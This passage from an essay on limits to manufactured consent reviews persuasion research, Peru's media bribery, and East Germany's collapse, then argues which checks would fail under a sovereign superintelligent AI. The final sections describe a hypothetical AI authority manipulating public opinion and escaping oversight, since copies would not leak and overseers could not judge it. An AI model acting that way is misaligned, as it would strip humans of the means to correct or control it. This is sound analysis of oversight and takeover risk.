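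The experiment involved several hundred people who had agreed to watch television for pay, and it lasted one month of an unusual year. Even so, it suggests a problem for Dahl's requirement that alternative sources of information exist. An independently owned source that is free to watch can still do very little to limit a persuader whose audience never watches it.

### When leaders agree and when they divide

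Broadcasting studies measure what one channel does. John Zaller, whose work on cues from party leaders Ingham discusses, asked in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) how the whole stream of messages from politicians, experts and journalists shapes opinion. In his model a message changes someone's mind only if she receives it and then accepts it:

P(persuaded) = P(receives) × P(accepts, having received)

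People who follow politics closely receive more messages and are better at rejecting those that conflict with their values. But to reject them, they usually need a signal of the conflict, such as an objection from a leader they trust. The table illustrates the effect with invented figures for people whose values conflict with a message.

| Attention to politics | Receives the message | Accepts it if all leaders agree | Persuaded | Accepts it if trusted leaders object | Persuaded |
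|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 90% | 18% | 90% | 18% |
| Middle | 60% | 90% | 54% | 50% | 30% |
| High | 90% | 90% | 81% | 10% | 9% |

People who pay the most attention are the easiest to persuade when leaders agree and the hardest when leaders are divided. During such divisions, people who pay moderate attention change their views most, because they hear the message but miss many of the objections.

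Zaller found the two patterns in American surveys about the Vietnam War. In 1964, when leaders of both parties mostly supported the war, support rose with political awareness among liberals as well as conservatives. By 1970 many prominent liberals had turned against the war, and so had the most aware liberals in the surveys, while the most aware conservatives still tended to support it.

This evidence is weaker than the broadcasting studies because much else changed between 1964 and 1970. Tens of thousands of Americans had died in the war by 1970, and citizens might have divided over it even if their leaders had not. Some politicians probably changed position because voters already had. But a simple reaction to bad news does not easily explain why greater awareness moved liberals and conservatives in the same direction in 1964 but in opposite directions in 1970.

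If Zaller is right, education and close attention do not protect people from an authority that nobody contradicts. The residents who studied their adviser's account of the local court most carefully would have been the most likely to vote to close it. A single trusted objector could have changed that, mainly by showing them that there were grounds for disagreement.

Zaller also argued in *The Myth of Massive Media Impact Revived* (1996) that rival election campaigns can both be powerful and still barely change the result, because their effects largely cancel out. Suppose one party's messages win over 15 voters in every 100 and the other party's win back 14. The net change is one voter in 100, but if one campaign stopped, opinion could move by 15 points. Researchers had often found small net changes like this, and some concluded that political persuasion is weak. But small effects in a balanced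 contest are poor evidence of what either side could do if its rival disappeared.

### One frame against two

Experiments can test directly whether opposing messages cancel out. Many use frames, which are ways of presenting an issue that emphasize one consideration over others. Someone who hears an extremist group's planned rally described as a question of free speech is more likely to allow it than someone who hears it described as a question of public safety, even though both know the same facts.

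Early experiments usually gave each person a single frame, and often found large effects. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004), Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault objected that in politics the other side normally replies. They asked people about an extremist rally and about government spending on the poor, giving some of them one frame and others both. A single frame pushed people towards its side, sometimes against their general values. People who heard both frames mostly chose the side that fitted those values.

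This is encouraging for premise 2. Each person who heard both frames could tell which side was closer to what she already cared about, so people did not simply end up halfway between the two. But hearing both sides did not give people those values, and it would protect someone less if the persuader had already changed her values.

Sniderman and Theriault's opposing frames were also about equally strong. Dennis Chong and James Druckman dropped this condition in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). They developed a strong and a weak frame for each side of an issue and gave people different combinations. According to the notes on the paper at adambrown.info, they thought earlier methods had exaggerated the importance of framing.

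One issue Chong and Druckman used was a proposal to limit a city's growth. The strong frame in favour was about preserving open space, and the weak one was about building a sense of community. The strong frame against was about the cost of housing, and the weak one was about whether voters were competent to decide such a technical question. They had tested the frames beforehand by asking other people which ones were effective.

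Two strong frames on opposite sides largely cancelled each other out. When a strong frame competed with a weak one, opinion moved towards the strong side. Sometimes the weak frame pushed people further towards its opponent, perhaps because a poor argument made the other side look better. The quality of the frames mattered more than how often people heard them. Chong and Druckman concluded that competition changes the influence of framing but does not remove it.

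The finding about repetition differs from the model of stubborn sources, in which a source that people encounter twice as often has twice the influence. An experiment lasting less than an hour cannot show the effect of a year of repetition, so both may be right about different situations. A strong frame may also be false. People may find an argument effective because it frightens them or mentions something they love, so a skilled persuader with a bad case could still have the stronger frame.

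Opposing messages can also fail to cancel out when people hear them at different times. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman presented opposing messages weeks apart instead of together. Most people gave more weight to the latest message because the effect of the earlier one had faded, although those who had thought hard about the first message tended to stick to it. A critic who speaks once is therefore at a disadvantage against an adviser who is present every day, including the day of the vote.

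### Rival AI persuaders

AI safety researchers have run similar contests between AI systems, hoping that people could use one system to expose the errors of another. In a debate, two systems argue for different answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Akbir Khan, John Hughes, Dan Valentine and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The judges answered questions about stories that only the debaters had read. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine.

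Human judges chose the correct answer out of two 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent with no help. Weaker AI systems acting as judges were right 76 per cent of the time after a debate and 48 per cent with no help. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, as Gentzkow and Kamenica's model of the two lawyers would predict. Persuasive skill helps the debater with the true answer more than the debater with the false one, provided that the judge can check what they cite.

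Part of the improvement comes from having an expert to question, so a fairer comparison is with a single adviser who may be arguing for the wrong answer. Julian Michael and colleagues made this comparison with human experts in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate between two rival experts, and 74 per cent after hearing one adviser.

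People who already hold strong opinions are harder to correct. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge factual claims about COVID-19 with help from either two opposed AI advisers or just one. Two advisers improved accuracy by 10 per cent overall. The gain was 15.2 per cent for people with mainstream views about the disease but only 4.7 per cent for sceptics.

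The questions in all these experiments had right answers, the opponents were evenly matched, and the judges paid attention because judging was their task. But whether to close a local court depends partly on what residents value, so no text contains the answer. An authority's AI might also be far more capable than its critic's, and then Chong and Druckman's contests between strong and weak frames may be the better guide.

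### The price of silence in Peru

Peru offers rare evidence of what a government thought its rivals were worth. In the 1990s, President Alberto Fujimori's secret-police chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, bribed judges, opposition politicians and media owners. He demanded receipts and filmed the handovers so he could ruin anyone who turned against him. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare, in US dollars, the bribes he paid between 1998 and 2000.

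| Recipients | Usual monthly bribe | Total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | 5,000 to 10,000 | About 250,000 |
| Politicians | 5,000 to 20,000 | Under 300,000 |
| Television channels | 500,000 to 1.5 million for the largest | Over 3 million |

The judges' total is a guess because the records are incomplete, but the gap is far too large for missing records to explain. The channel with the most viewers received about five times as much as all the bribed opposition politicians combined.

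Another station, Channel 2, signed a contract worth half a million dollars a month that let Montesinos review its news programmes before they aired and barred it from mentioning election candidates without his written approval. He boasted of meeting television owners every day to plan the evening news.

McMillan and Zoido conclude that television was the strongest check on the government. One reason they give is that Montesinos needed to buy only some opposition politicians but every popular channel. Fujimori's party had 51 of the 120 seats in Congress after the 2000 election and needed ten more votes for a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to change sides and five more to act as informants. If one asked for too much, he could try another. But a single popular channel could expose him even if he had bought all the others, so each owner could demand a high price, as in Besley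 and Prat's model of capture.

The same explanation weakens the conclusion. A bribe is only a minimum estimate of what someone's cooperation was worth to Montesinos, since he would not have paid more than it was worth. He may have valued control of the Supreme Court as much as control of television and paid less for it only because judges were easy to replace. By 1997 Fujimori had put 73 per cent of judges on provisional terms, so the government could dismiss them.

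McMillan and Zoido's second argument does not depend on bargaining power. Citizens can bring down a government that breaks the rules, but each has little reason to act unless she expects others to. When a scandal appears on television, viewers learn about it and also learn that everyone else knows. Judges and politicians rarely reach so many people at once. The checks also support one another, since an honest judge who discovered corruption would have needed someone to report it.

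The Peruvian government could use force when bribes failed, but doing so hurt it politically. Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, later said he had turned down a $19 million bribe. After his channel broadcast investigations of the secret police in 1997, the government took away his citizenship, which made it illegal for him to own a television channel, and a compliant judge gave control to friendlier shareholders. Crowds protested in Lima, Peru's bishops objected, and the case damaged the government's reputation abroad.

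Montesinos did not buy every critic. A few newspapers and magazines kept criticising the government despite harassment that ranged from libel suits to arbitrary detention and death threats. One was El Comercio, which printed 80,000 copies. "What do I care about El Comercio?" Montesinos said. Its owners, whose family had run it for a century, may have valued its reputation too highly to take a bribe. They also owned Channel N, a cable channel that most Peruvians could not afford and that had an audience in the tens of thousands. Channel N showed an opposition candidate's press conference that Montesinos said "never existed" because, he claimed, no television channel had shown it.

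In September 2000 an opposition congressman obtained one of Montesinos's own videotapes. It showed Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, who was receiving 15,000 dollars a month to join Fujimori's side. Channel N played the tape repeatedly. Montesinos ordered the other channels to play it down, but they began to show it too, perhaps because too many people had already heard about it. Kouri said on television that the money was a personal loan. Montesinos and Fujimori fled the country, and Fujimori resigned by fax from Japan.

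The tape was probably not the only cause of the collapse. Many people believed that Fujimori had rigged his re-election that May, and after the broadcast he and Montesinos threatened each other. But Channel N had been criticising the government for some time to little visible effect. It had too few viewers to match, by persuasion alone, the nine points that NTV took from Unity in Russia. The tape was something other channels could copy, and viewers who had never trusted Channel N could see the money for themselves.

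## Exit, experience and private doubt: limits that need no rival persuader

In May 1989 the government of East Germany announced that 98.85 per cent of voters had approved its candidates in local elections. The communist party had ruled for forty years without a legal opposition, and it controlled every broadcaster and daily newspaper. In November crowds crossed the Berlin Wall, and less than a year later East Germany ceased to exist.

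Premise 3 holds that only rivals would limit manufactured consent enough. East Germany is a good test because the party had so little competition at home. It did have a rival in West Germany, whose television most East Germans watched, but the television may have been the weakest limit. East Germans could also try to leave, they saw for themselves what the shops lacked, and they could keep their real opinions private.

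### Leaving

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses when a firm, organisation or country gets worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or complain and press for change, which he called voice.

Exit can limit a ruler in two ways. When people leave, the ruler loses workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Having other places to go also gives those who stay a standard for judging their own government. Sealing the border stops people from leaving, but they may still compare their government with those elsewhere.

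Leaving is much harder than voting, so it can be better evidence of what people think. If a third of the residents moved to a town that had kept its own court after the 92 to 8 vote to close theirs, the authority would have good reason to doubt that the vote reflected what residents thought.

But exit can also help to manufacture consent. Suppose 60 out of 100 residents want to close the court and 40 want to keep it. If 30 of the 40 move away in disgust before the vote, the authority wins by 60 to 10, with 86 per cent of the vote, without changing anyone's mind.

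Hirschman had noticed something similar in Nigeria, where the state railway kept giving bad service even as it lost customers to lorries. Those customers were the ones who would have complained most, and the railway could afford to lose them because the government covered its losses. Hirschman also knew the problem from his own life, having left Germany as a young man in 1933. Heins (2020) quotes his recollection that the young Jews who emigrated after Hitler took power left behind a "severely weakened" community.

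East Germany treated mass exit as a threat, but it also used exit to get rid of some of its critics. About three million people had left by 1961, when the government built the Wall to keep the rest in. It later stripped the singer Wolf Biermann of his citizenship while he was on tour in the West, and it sold tens of thousands of political prisoners to West Germany.

In 1989 Hungary, also a communist state, reopened the way out for East Germans. It began taking down its border fence with Austria in May, and on 11 September it let them cross freely. More than 20,000 did so by the end of the month. West Germany recognised them as its own citizens, so they could settle there at once.

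This time the departures made protest stronger. *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (Hirschman, 1993) argues that exit and voice, which had mostly been alternatives in East Germany, combined to bring down the regime. Some demonstrators in Leipzig shouted "We want out" and others "We're staying here", which activists later told Hirschman also meant "you won't get rid of us". In early October, trains carrying refugees from the West German embassy in Prague passed through Dresden, and thousands of people gathered at the station, many hoping to climb aboard. Anyone who saw the crowds or the clashes with police could tell that the government was losing control.

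Exit does not always have this effect. Pfaff (2006) argues in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* that departures can set off protest by showing how discontented people are, but can also break up the groups of friends and colleagues that protest depends on. None of this could have happened in 1989 if East Germans had had nowhere to go.

### Watching another country

*Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) found that West German television increased East Germans' support for their regime. Many scholars had credited it with undermining the regime, because it let East Germans compare their lives with those of richer and freer people who spoke the same language.

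Kern and Hainmueller used a survey of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, from the winter before the Wall fell. Viewers and non-viewers supported the regime about equally, but viewers had chosen to watch, so they compared places with and without a signal, as the study of NTV in Russia did. Hills and distance cut off most of the Dresden district from the western signal. There, 64 per cent of respondents never watched West German television, compared with 2 per cent in the other districts. Dresden was otherwise much like the rest of the country, and East Germans moved house so rarely that few can have chosen where to live for its television reception.

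For about 62 per cent of the respondents, where they lived determined whether they watched. The effect on those people is the difference in opinion between the regions divided by that share. If support were 0.13 points higher outside Dresden, for example, television would have raised it by 0.13/0.62, or about 0.2 points. Kern and Hainmueller estimated that watching raised agreement with three statements in favour of the regime by about that much on a four-point scale.

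They think the main reason is that people watched for fun. Television made viewers much more satisfied with their leisure, in a country with few restaurants, cinemas or clubs. Reports of crime and unemployment may also have made West Germany less appealing to some viewers, but the evidence for this was weaker.

Applications to emigrate fit the same pattern. In Dresden district counties with no West German television reception, an average of about 6 in every 1,000 people applied each year between 1985 and 1988, compared with fewer than 3 in counties with at least partial reception. When officials ordered the town of Weissenberg to take down an illegal satellite dish, its mayor and local party officials objected that residents had become "much more content" and had withdrawn all their applications to leave. In August 1988 the party leadership legalised almost all private dishes.

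The survey covered only the young, and some of them may have hidden their opinions, although they filled in unmarked questionnaires and put them in a sealed urn. Hiding opinions would distort the result only if people in Dresden did it more, or less, than people elsewhere. A more important limitation is that Dresden was not cut off from the West, since its people could listen to western radio and get letters from relatives. The study therefore shows what television added for people who already knew about West Germany, not how they would have felt if no such country had existed.

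Kern argued in a later article that television did not help to spur the revolution either, although it might have helped once the protests began by showing people in one city that others were marching. The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011) summarises the article.

An experiment in Beijing suggests that access to uncensored information matters less than what people choose to look for. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave some university students, but not others, free software for bypassing China's internet censorship. According to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, about 1,400 students took part between 2015 and 2017. Free access alone did not lead students to read politically sensitive news.

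For a few months, Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students to read foreign news sites by paying them small sums for quizzes whose answers they could find there. These students kept reading after the payments stopped, unlike most of the Fox viewers whom Broockman and Kalla paid to watch CNN. The students came to know more and trust the government less. The American Economic Association adds that they became more pessimistic about the economy and more likely to plan to leave China. Foreign entertainment, by contrast, seems to have made East Germans more willing to stay.

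The students passed on little of what they had learned. Chen and Yang calculate that censorship could survive even if many people had uncensored access, because most would not look for sensitive news and would hear little of it from those who did. The study gives premise 3 some support, since the students who changed their minds did so after someone outside the government pointed them to another source.

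### What people find out for themselves

A hungry person knows that food is short without reading it in a newspaper. Schumpeter had this kind of limit in mind when he wrote that advertising could not sustain a bad cigarette, and it seems to require no rival.

Shortages may help explain where the East German protests started. According to a 1995 article in Partisan Review, the movement began in Leipzig, while Berlin had better food supplies and services than the rest of the country. But Leipzig also had a church that sheltered critics of the government and a trade fair that brought in western reporters, so shortages are only one possible reason.

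People also can't tell from a shortage alone who is to blame. Chen and Yang studied this in earlier work on the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed tens of millions of people and which the government blamed on the weather. People who had gone hungry where rainfall was normal were more likely to blame the government, and they still trusted local officials less half a century later. Hunger reduced trust less where there had been a drought.

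Hunger was likely under either a drought or a disastrous policy, so people could not tell from hunger alone which they were suffering from. But hunger in a year of normal rain was likely only under the policy. The government controlled the newspapers but not the rain, so anyone who had worked in the fields that year could check the official excuse of drought.

Many official excuses are harder to check. Residents can tell that their local court takes 20 weeks to settle a dispute, but not whether the replacement an authority proposes would take 10. To know that, they would need to see a town that had tried it, so experience often works best when residents can also compare their town with others.

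### Minds and tongues

The philosopher Baruch Spinoza thought rulers faced a more basic obstacle. In the last chapter of his *Tractatus Theologico-Politicus* (1670), he wrote that if minds were as easy to control as tongues, "every king would sit safely on his throne". A ruler can make people say things, but no one can hand over her judgment to someone else, even if she wants to.

Steinberg, in *Spinoza's curious defense of toleration*, argues that Spinoza defended toleration without relying on the common grounds that rulers may be mistaken, that there are many good ways to live, or that people have a right to their beliefs. Spinoza was certain of his own conclusions about God and ethics, and he thought that a right extends only as far as the power to exercise it. On this view, rulers have no right to dictate beliefs because they are unable to do so. A ruler who gained that power would, by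 Spinoza's reasoning, also gain the right.

Spinoza also conceded, in chapter 17, that a ruler can find many ways besides giving orders to get most subjects to believe, love and hate what the ruler wishes. His preface describes a religion so full of dogma that people have no room left in their minds, not "even enough to doubt with". His argument about tongues shows that compulsion fails to change minds, but it does not apply to the residents' adviser because the adviser never compelled anyone.

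The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier makes the stronger claim in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that persuasion usually fails too. He argues from evolution that if listeners had believed whatever they heard, speakers would have exploited them, and people who ignored everyone would have done better. Communication could last only because listeners evolved to check whether a claim fits what they already believe, whether the argument for it is good, and whether the speaker is competent and has their interests at heart. Mercier thinks that people are more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, and that propaganda mostly works on those who already agree with it.

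Part of his evidence comes from American elections. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and found that contact from campaigns, such as leaflets and visits, had an average effect of about zero on how people voted in general elections. But these voters knew which party they preferred and could hear from both sides. Zaller's work on balanced campaigns suggests that hearing the other side may explain much of their resistance to persuasion.

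The checks Mercier describes also depend on where people's existing beliefs came from. Someone who has learned most of what she knows from one source will find that source's next claim plausible. If its advice has been right for years and its goals seem to match hers, she is sensible to trust it by Mercier's own standards. The Germans who resisted anti-Semitic radio had older beliefs to judge it by.

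### Opinions that people hide

The communist party was better at shaping what East Germans said than what they thought. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) describes public support for something people privately dislike as preference falsification, and he uses it to explain why revolutions come as a surprise.

In his model, each person has a private preference x, which runs from 0 for complete agreement with the government to 1 for complete agreement with the opposition. In public she has to pick a side. Each side rewards its supporters, with friendship and protection for example, and the rewards grow with its size. She also values being honest about what she thinks. If she expects a share S of the public to support the opposition, she will join it when

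F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

F is the reward for supporting the opposition, f is the reward for supporting the government, and N is the satisfaction of being honest, which is larger the closer a person's public position is to her private one. When S is close to zero, even someone who hates the government may do better by publicly supporting it.

Each person therefore has a threshold, which is the amount of opposition she needs to see before she joins in. Suppose ten residents of a town all privately want to keep their local court, but saying so is risky. The table shows how many others each resident needs to see speaking out before she does.

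| Thresholds of the ten residents | How many end up speaking out |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 2 |

In the first row, nobody wants to object first, so the authority appears to have unanimous support. In the second, one resident has lost her job and has nothing left to fear, so she objects. The resident with a threshold of 1 joins her, two objectors are enough for the next resident, and soon all ten are objecting. In the third row, one resident is slightly more cautious than in the second, and the protest stops at two. Each resident's opinion of the court is the same in all three rows, so an observer who knew exactly what those opinions were, but not how brave each resident was, could not tell which row the town was in.

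Iran's revolution fits this well. Kuran reports that in September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that he expected the Shah to survive. The Shah's wife first heard Khomeini's name that May and asked who he was.

Hidden opposition would also explain how quickly Leipzig's protests grew. The city's St Nicholas Church had held prayers for peace on Monday evenings since the early 1980s, and The Wilson Quarterly's *Before the Fall* quotes its pastor calling the church "the one space someone could express themselves". A few thousand people marched through the city one Monday in late September 1989. About 70,000 came on 9 October, although according to *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* no group had organised the gathering. Joining became safer as the crowds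 grew.

But Kuran's theory is hard to test, because researchers rarely know what people privately thought before a revolution, and afterwards people have reason to exaggerate how long they had opposed the old regime. The survey that Kern and Hainmueller used is a rare exception. A few months before the protests, 64 per cent of its young respondents said they were largely or fully convinced of Marxism-Leninism. In the free election of March 1990, the party's successor won 16 per cent of the national vote. The electorate was older than the survey sample, and some respondents may not have trusted the sealed urn. Even so, the gap suggests that many East Germans changed their minds during 1989, rather than revealing a settled opposition they had been hiding. Perhaps they had never before seen an alternative that might succeed.

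Hidden opposition also does little to restrain a government that is willing and able to shoot. East Germans rose up in June 1953, and Soviet tanks crushed the revolt. As *Demise of the Soviet Bloc* explains, Soviet leaders before Mikhail Gorbachev regarded Eastern Europe as an extension of their country's frontiers. In 1989 Gorbachev kept his troops in their barracks.

Private doubt may also fade. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Kuran argued that when people stop voicing an opinion, others stop hearing the reasons for it, and a later generation may never think of it. And private doubt helps only against an authority that controls what people say. The residents who voted 92 to 8 could have cast secret ballots without fear, but if their adviser had really changed their minds, they would have had no hidden opinion to reveal.

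### Rulers who die

Even a ruler who prevents exit and silences doubt eventually has to hand over power. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession has been one of the main limits on totalitarian governments, which try to control nearly every part of life. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), he argues that such governments needed only a small part of their violence to stay in power and used most of it to turn ordinary people into willing servants. They were therefore attempting something close to dominating control over opinion.

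The Soviet and Chinese governments did not sustain their most extreme repression for long. In a preview of the chapter on Econlib (2005), Caplan notes that the Soviet government killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to relatively normal lives after Mao's death. Hitler's government lost a war before it had to sustain its repression under a successor.

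Caplan's explanation is that a totalitarian state that cuts itself off falls behind other countries, so it has to let its future leaders learn about the outside world. Some of them then lose faith in the system. A totalitarian state that ruled the whole world would avoid this problem, because there would be no better-off neighbour to disillusion its future leaders and no other country to fall behind. Caplan concluded that the great political danger was world government and the great technical danger was any technology that solved the problem of succession. In a passage he quoted on Econlib (2008), he estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand.

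He also makes an argument on the other side in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Part 6*, which discusses George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He suggests that totalitarian governments keep power by making people fear foreign enemies. A world state would have none. It could invent some, or blame traitors at home, but it would lose an excuse that real governments have found very useful.

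Caplan's examples are few, and others point the other way. Stalin succeeded Lenin and was far more brutal. The Kim family has passed North Korea from father to son twice without loosening its control much. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied dictators who died in office after the Second World War and found that their regimes usually survived them. The Soviet regime outlived Stalin by 38 years. A ruler's death seems more likely to interrupt one person's project than to end a system, and what the successor does next depends on what he has come to believe.

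### What the other limits need

Historically, rival powers have not been the only limit on manufactured consent. Chinese farmers worked out for themselves that the weather had not caused their hunger, and some Germans rejected anti-Semitic broadcasts when they had no other station to turn to. In East Germany, the most popular rival voice seems to have made young people more content with the regime, while the opening of a border and seeing other people protest helped bring the regime down.

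Someone defending premise 3 could reply that West Germany was itself a rival, and that exit and comparison are just rivalry between states. That is a fair point about those two limits, but West Germany did not have to persuade anyone to provide them. It only had to exist, be better off and let people in. Memory, hunger and mortality do not depend on a rival state at all. Still, each limit has its own conditions.

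| Limit | What it needs in order to hold |
|---|---|
| Departures | Somewhere to go that the authority does not control, an authority that would miss the people who leave, and enough critics who stay |
| Comparison | A visible alternative, and people who look at it for more than entertainment |
| Experience | Effects that people can feel soon enough to act on, and facts that let them check the official excuse |
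| Resistant audiences | Beliefs that people did not get from the authority |
| Private doubt | A difference between what people think and what they say, a way for them to discover one another, and an authority that cannot or will not use enough force |
| Succession | A ruler who dies or steps down, and successors whose opinions the ruler did not fully shape |

These conditions often went unmet even under human rulers. East Germany's government lasted four decades, and its people had to wait until Hungary opened a border and the Soviet Union declined to intervene.

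## Which limits fail under a single superintelligent authority

Other governments helped East Germans to free themselves. If one AI held supreme authority everywhere, there would be no other governments to help.

Premise 4 is that a sovereign AI would face no rivals of the kind that limit human rulers. Some limits would disappear by definition, because a singleton is a world order with no effective rival. Some would disappear only if the AI could overcome them, which is an empirical question. Others would last as long as the AI chose to leave them alone.

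| Limit | What it rests on | How a sovereign AI would remove it | What might remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing leaders | Someone who can gain power by opposing the ruler | By definition for the highest office, by ability for influence over opinion | Critics who can argue but cannot take over |
| Independent press | Separate owners, an audience, and facts that readers can check | By ability or by choice | Outlets that few people read, or that rely on the AI for research |
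| Exit and comparison | Places the authority does not govern | By definition, if it governs everywhere | Moves between towns with different local rules |
| Divided government | Offices that can block one another | By definition at the top | Courts and councils that the AI chooses to obey |
| Human officials | People whose work the ruler needs | By ability, once machines do the work | Posts that the AI reserves for people |
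| Experience | Effects that people can feel and trace to a cause | Partly by ability | Delay, hunger and whatever else people notice for themselves |
| Resistant audiences | Beliefs that people got from somewhere else | By ability, perhaps slowly | Memories, and convictions that families pass on |
| Private doubt | A gap between what people think and say, and a way to discover one another | By ability | Doubts that nobody has talked people out of |
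| Succession | Rulers who die or step down | By ability, since software does not age | Replacement by a new version, if the AI permits it |

### What the definition settles

A singleton could set up courts and obey them for centuries, but no other branch of government could make it do so.

Nobody could leave a singleton that governed the whole world, but people could still move within it. Suppose it lets every town decide whether to keep its local court, and over five years 8,000 people move to towns that kept one while 2,000 move the other way. The AI might learn more from these moves than from a vote, but they would put no pressure on it, because it would lose no workers or taxpayers. It would learn less from them if it had advised people on where to live.

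The definition of a singleton does not settle whether anyone could compete with it for influence over opinion. A newspaper, a church or a neighbour could still contradict it. Whether that would limit the singleton depends on how well they could judge what it was doing and how persuasive they were compared with it.

### Checks that depend on the same ability

Rost gives a reason to expect such critics to fail together. He argues that theories of government assume rulers and the people they rule have roughly equal mental abilities, which he calls cognitive comparability. The philosopher John Rawls wanted citizens to be able to follow the reasons given for the most basic laws. Pettit wants them to be able to contest what a government does, so they must be able to recognise when it is acting arbitrarily. Joseph Raz allowed that people may obey an authority whose reasoning they cannot follow,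 if obeying helps them do what they already have reason to do. But on Rost's reading, they must still be able to judge its record.

He tests this on an arrangement much more limited than a sovereign AI, in which a superintelligent system has a fixed task, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. The system sincerely tries to do its job, and people can suspend or dissolve it and must periodically renew its mandate. He judges the arrangement by six standards: legitimacy, accountability, openness to correction, freedom from domination, limits on its scope, and resilience when something goes wrong.

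He finds structural failures on four of them. Better institutions might repair two, the tendency of its scope to grow and the danger of relying on a single system. He thinks the other two, the failures of legitimacy and freedom from domination, would require new political theory. A sovereign AI with an open-ended mandate would presumably do worse.

Rost compares this with a central bank. Elected politicians let experts set interest rates but hold them to account in three ways: the bank publishes its reasoning, its leaders answer questions from the legislature, and politicians choose who runs it. A weakness in one check need not spread to the others. If the minutes are obscure, legislators can still question the governor. If the governor is evasive, politicians can see whether inflation met its target and appoint someone else.

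Suppose a superintelligence runs something more complicated than interest rates. Legislators might see the results but be unable to tell what caused them. They might not understand its testimony, and they could not replace it as they would a person. All three checks depend on the legislators' own ability to judge the authority's performance, so losing that ability weakens all three.

Suppose each of three checks misses a serious abuse 20 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it in 0.8 per cent of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all depend on one ability, which fails 20 per cent of the time, they all miss it in 20 per cent of cases, and adding a fourth check that depends on the same ability would not lower that figure.

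An opposition leader, an editor or a judge who wanted to challenge the residents' adviser would have to understand its case for closing the court well enough to find the flaw. But some limits do not require anyone to understand the authority. People can leave a country without knowing how its government reasons, and death ends a ruler's power whether or not anyone understands the ruler.

Part of Rost's conclusion follows from his definitions. He calls a gap in ability "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the authority well enough to keep the checks working, so the checks fail under a radical gap by definition. Whether a superintelligence would create such a gap on a particular subject remains open. Checking a solution is often easier than finding it, and someone who could never have designed a faster court can still measure how long its cases take. Rost partly allows for this when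 he suggests restricting such a system to areas where people can judge it by outcomes. He also distinguishes hidden reasoning, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning that no human could follow even with full access.

He does consider the objection that a superior mind was bound to fail standards taken from democratic theory. He answers that existing institutions have mixed results under the same standards, and that central banks largely meet the one for accountability. That is a fair reply to the charge of bias, but it doesn't fix the problem with the definition.

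Rost also says he assumed a single AI because it was the simplest case. His analysis, particularly of domination and resilience, would change if there were several superintelligent systems with different aims that checked one another. He suggests that any workable proposal might need such systems. If people could rely on one system to explain what another was doing, they might gain some of the judgment they lacked. The failure he describes therefore comes from the AI's monopoly as well as its superior intelligence.

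### Officials who can refuse or talk

Human rulers also depend on the people who carry out their orders. In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher (2025) lists dozens of what he calls implicit guardrails, which restrain institutions because people staff them. Employees can resign, soldiers can refuse to fire, and clerks can leak documents to reporters. Leaders know this, so they avoid some abuses. If machines do the work, these restraints disappear unless someone deliberately replaces them.

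Manufacturing consent has usually taken a large staff. A human government that wanted to mislead residents about their court would need analysts to select the facts, pollsters to find out which ones worked, and writers to answer questions. Suppose each of them has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the scheme. The chance that at least one does so is about 10 per cent with ten people and about 63 per cent with 100 (1 − 0.99^100). A sovereign AI could do all this work itself. Even if it used 100 copies, they would probably all make the same decision, so the chance of exposure would not grow with their number.

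Fisher mostly worries about a human leader who commands obedient machines. He adds that such a leader could read everyone's messages, which governments have long been able to record but have never had enough people to analyse. A sovereign AI would need even less human help than this leader.

Soldiers' refusal to obey often fails to restrain human rulers too. Fisher writes that most soldiers would never fire on civilians, which seems too hopeful. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government jailed him and sent the army in anyway. Developers could also build machines to refuse illegal orders or report them. Such machines might restrain a human president, but a sovereign AI would have little reason to expect refusal from subordinate systems that shared its aims.

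### How well AI persuades now

Critics who understood the authority would still have to persuade people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes with a partner trying to change their minds, and rated it again.

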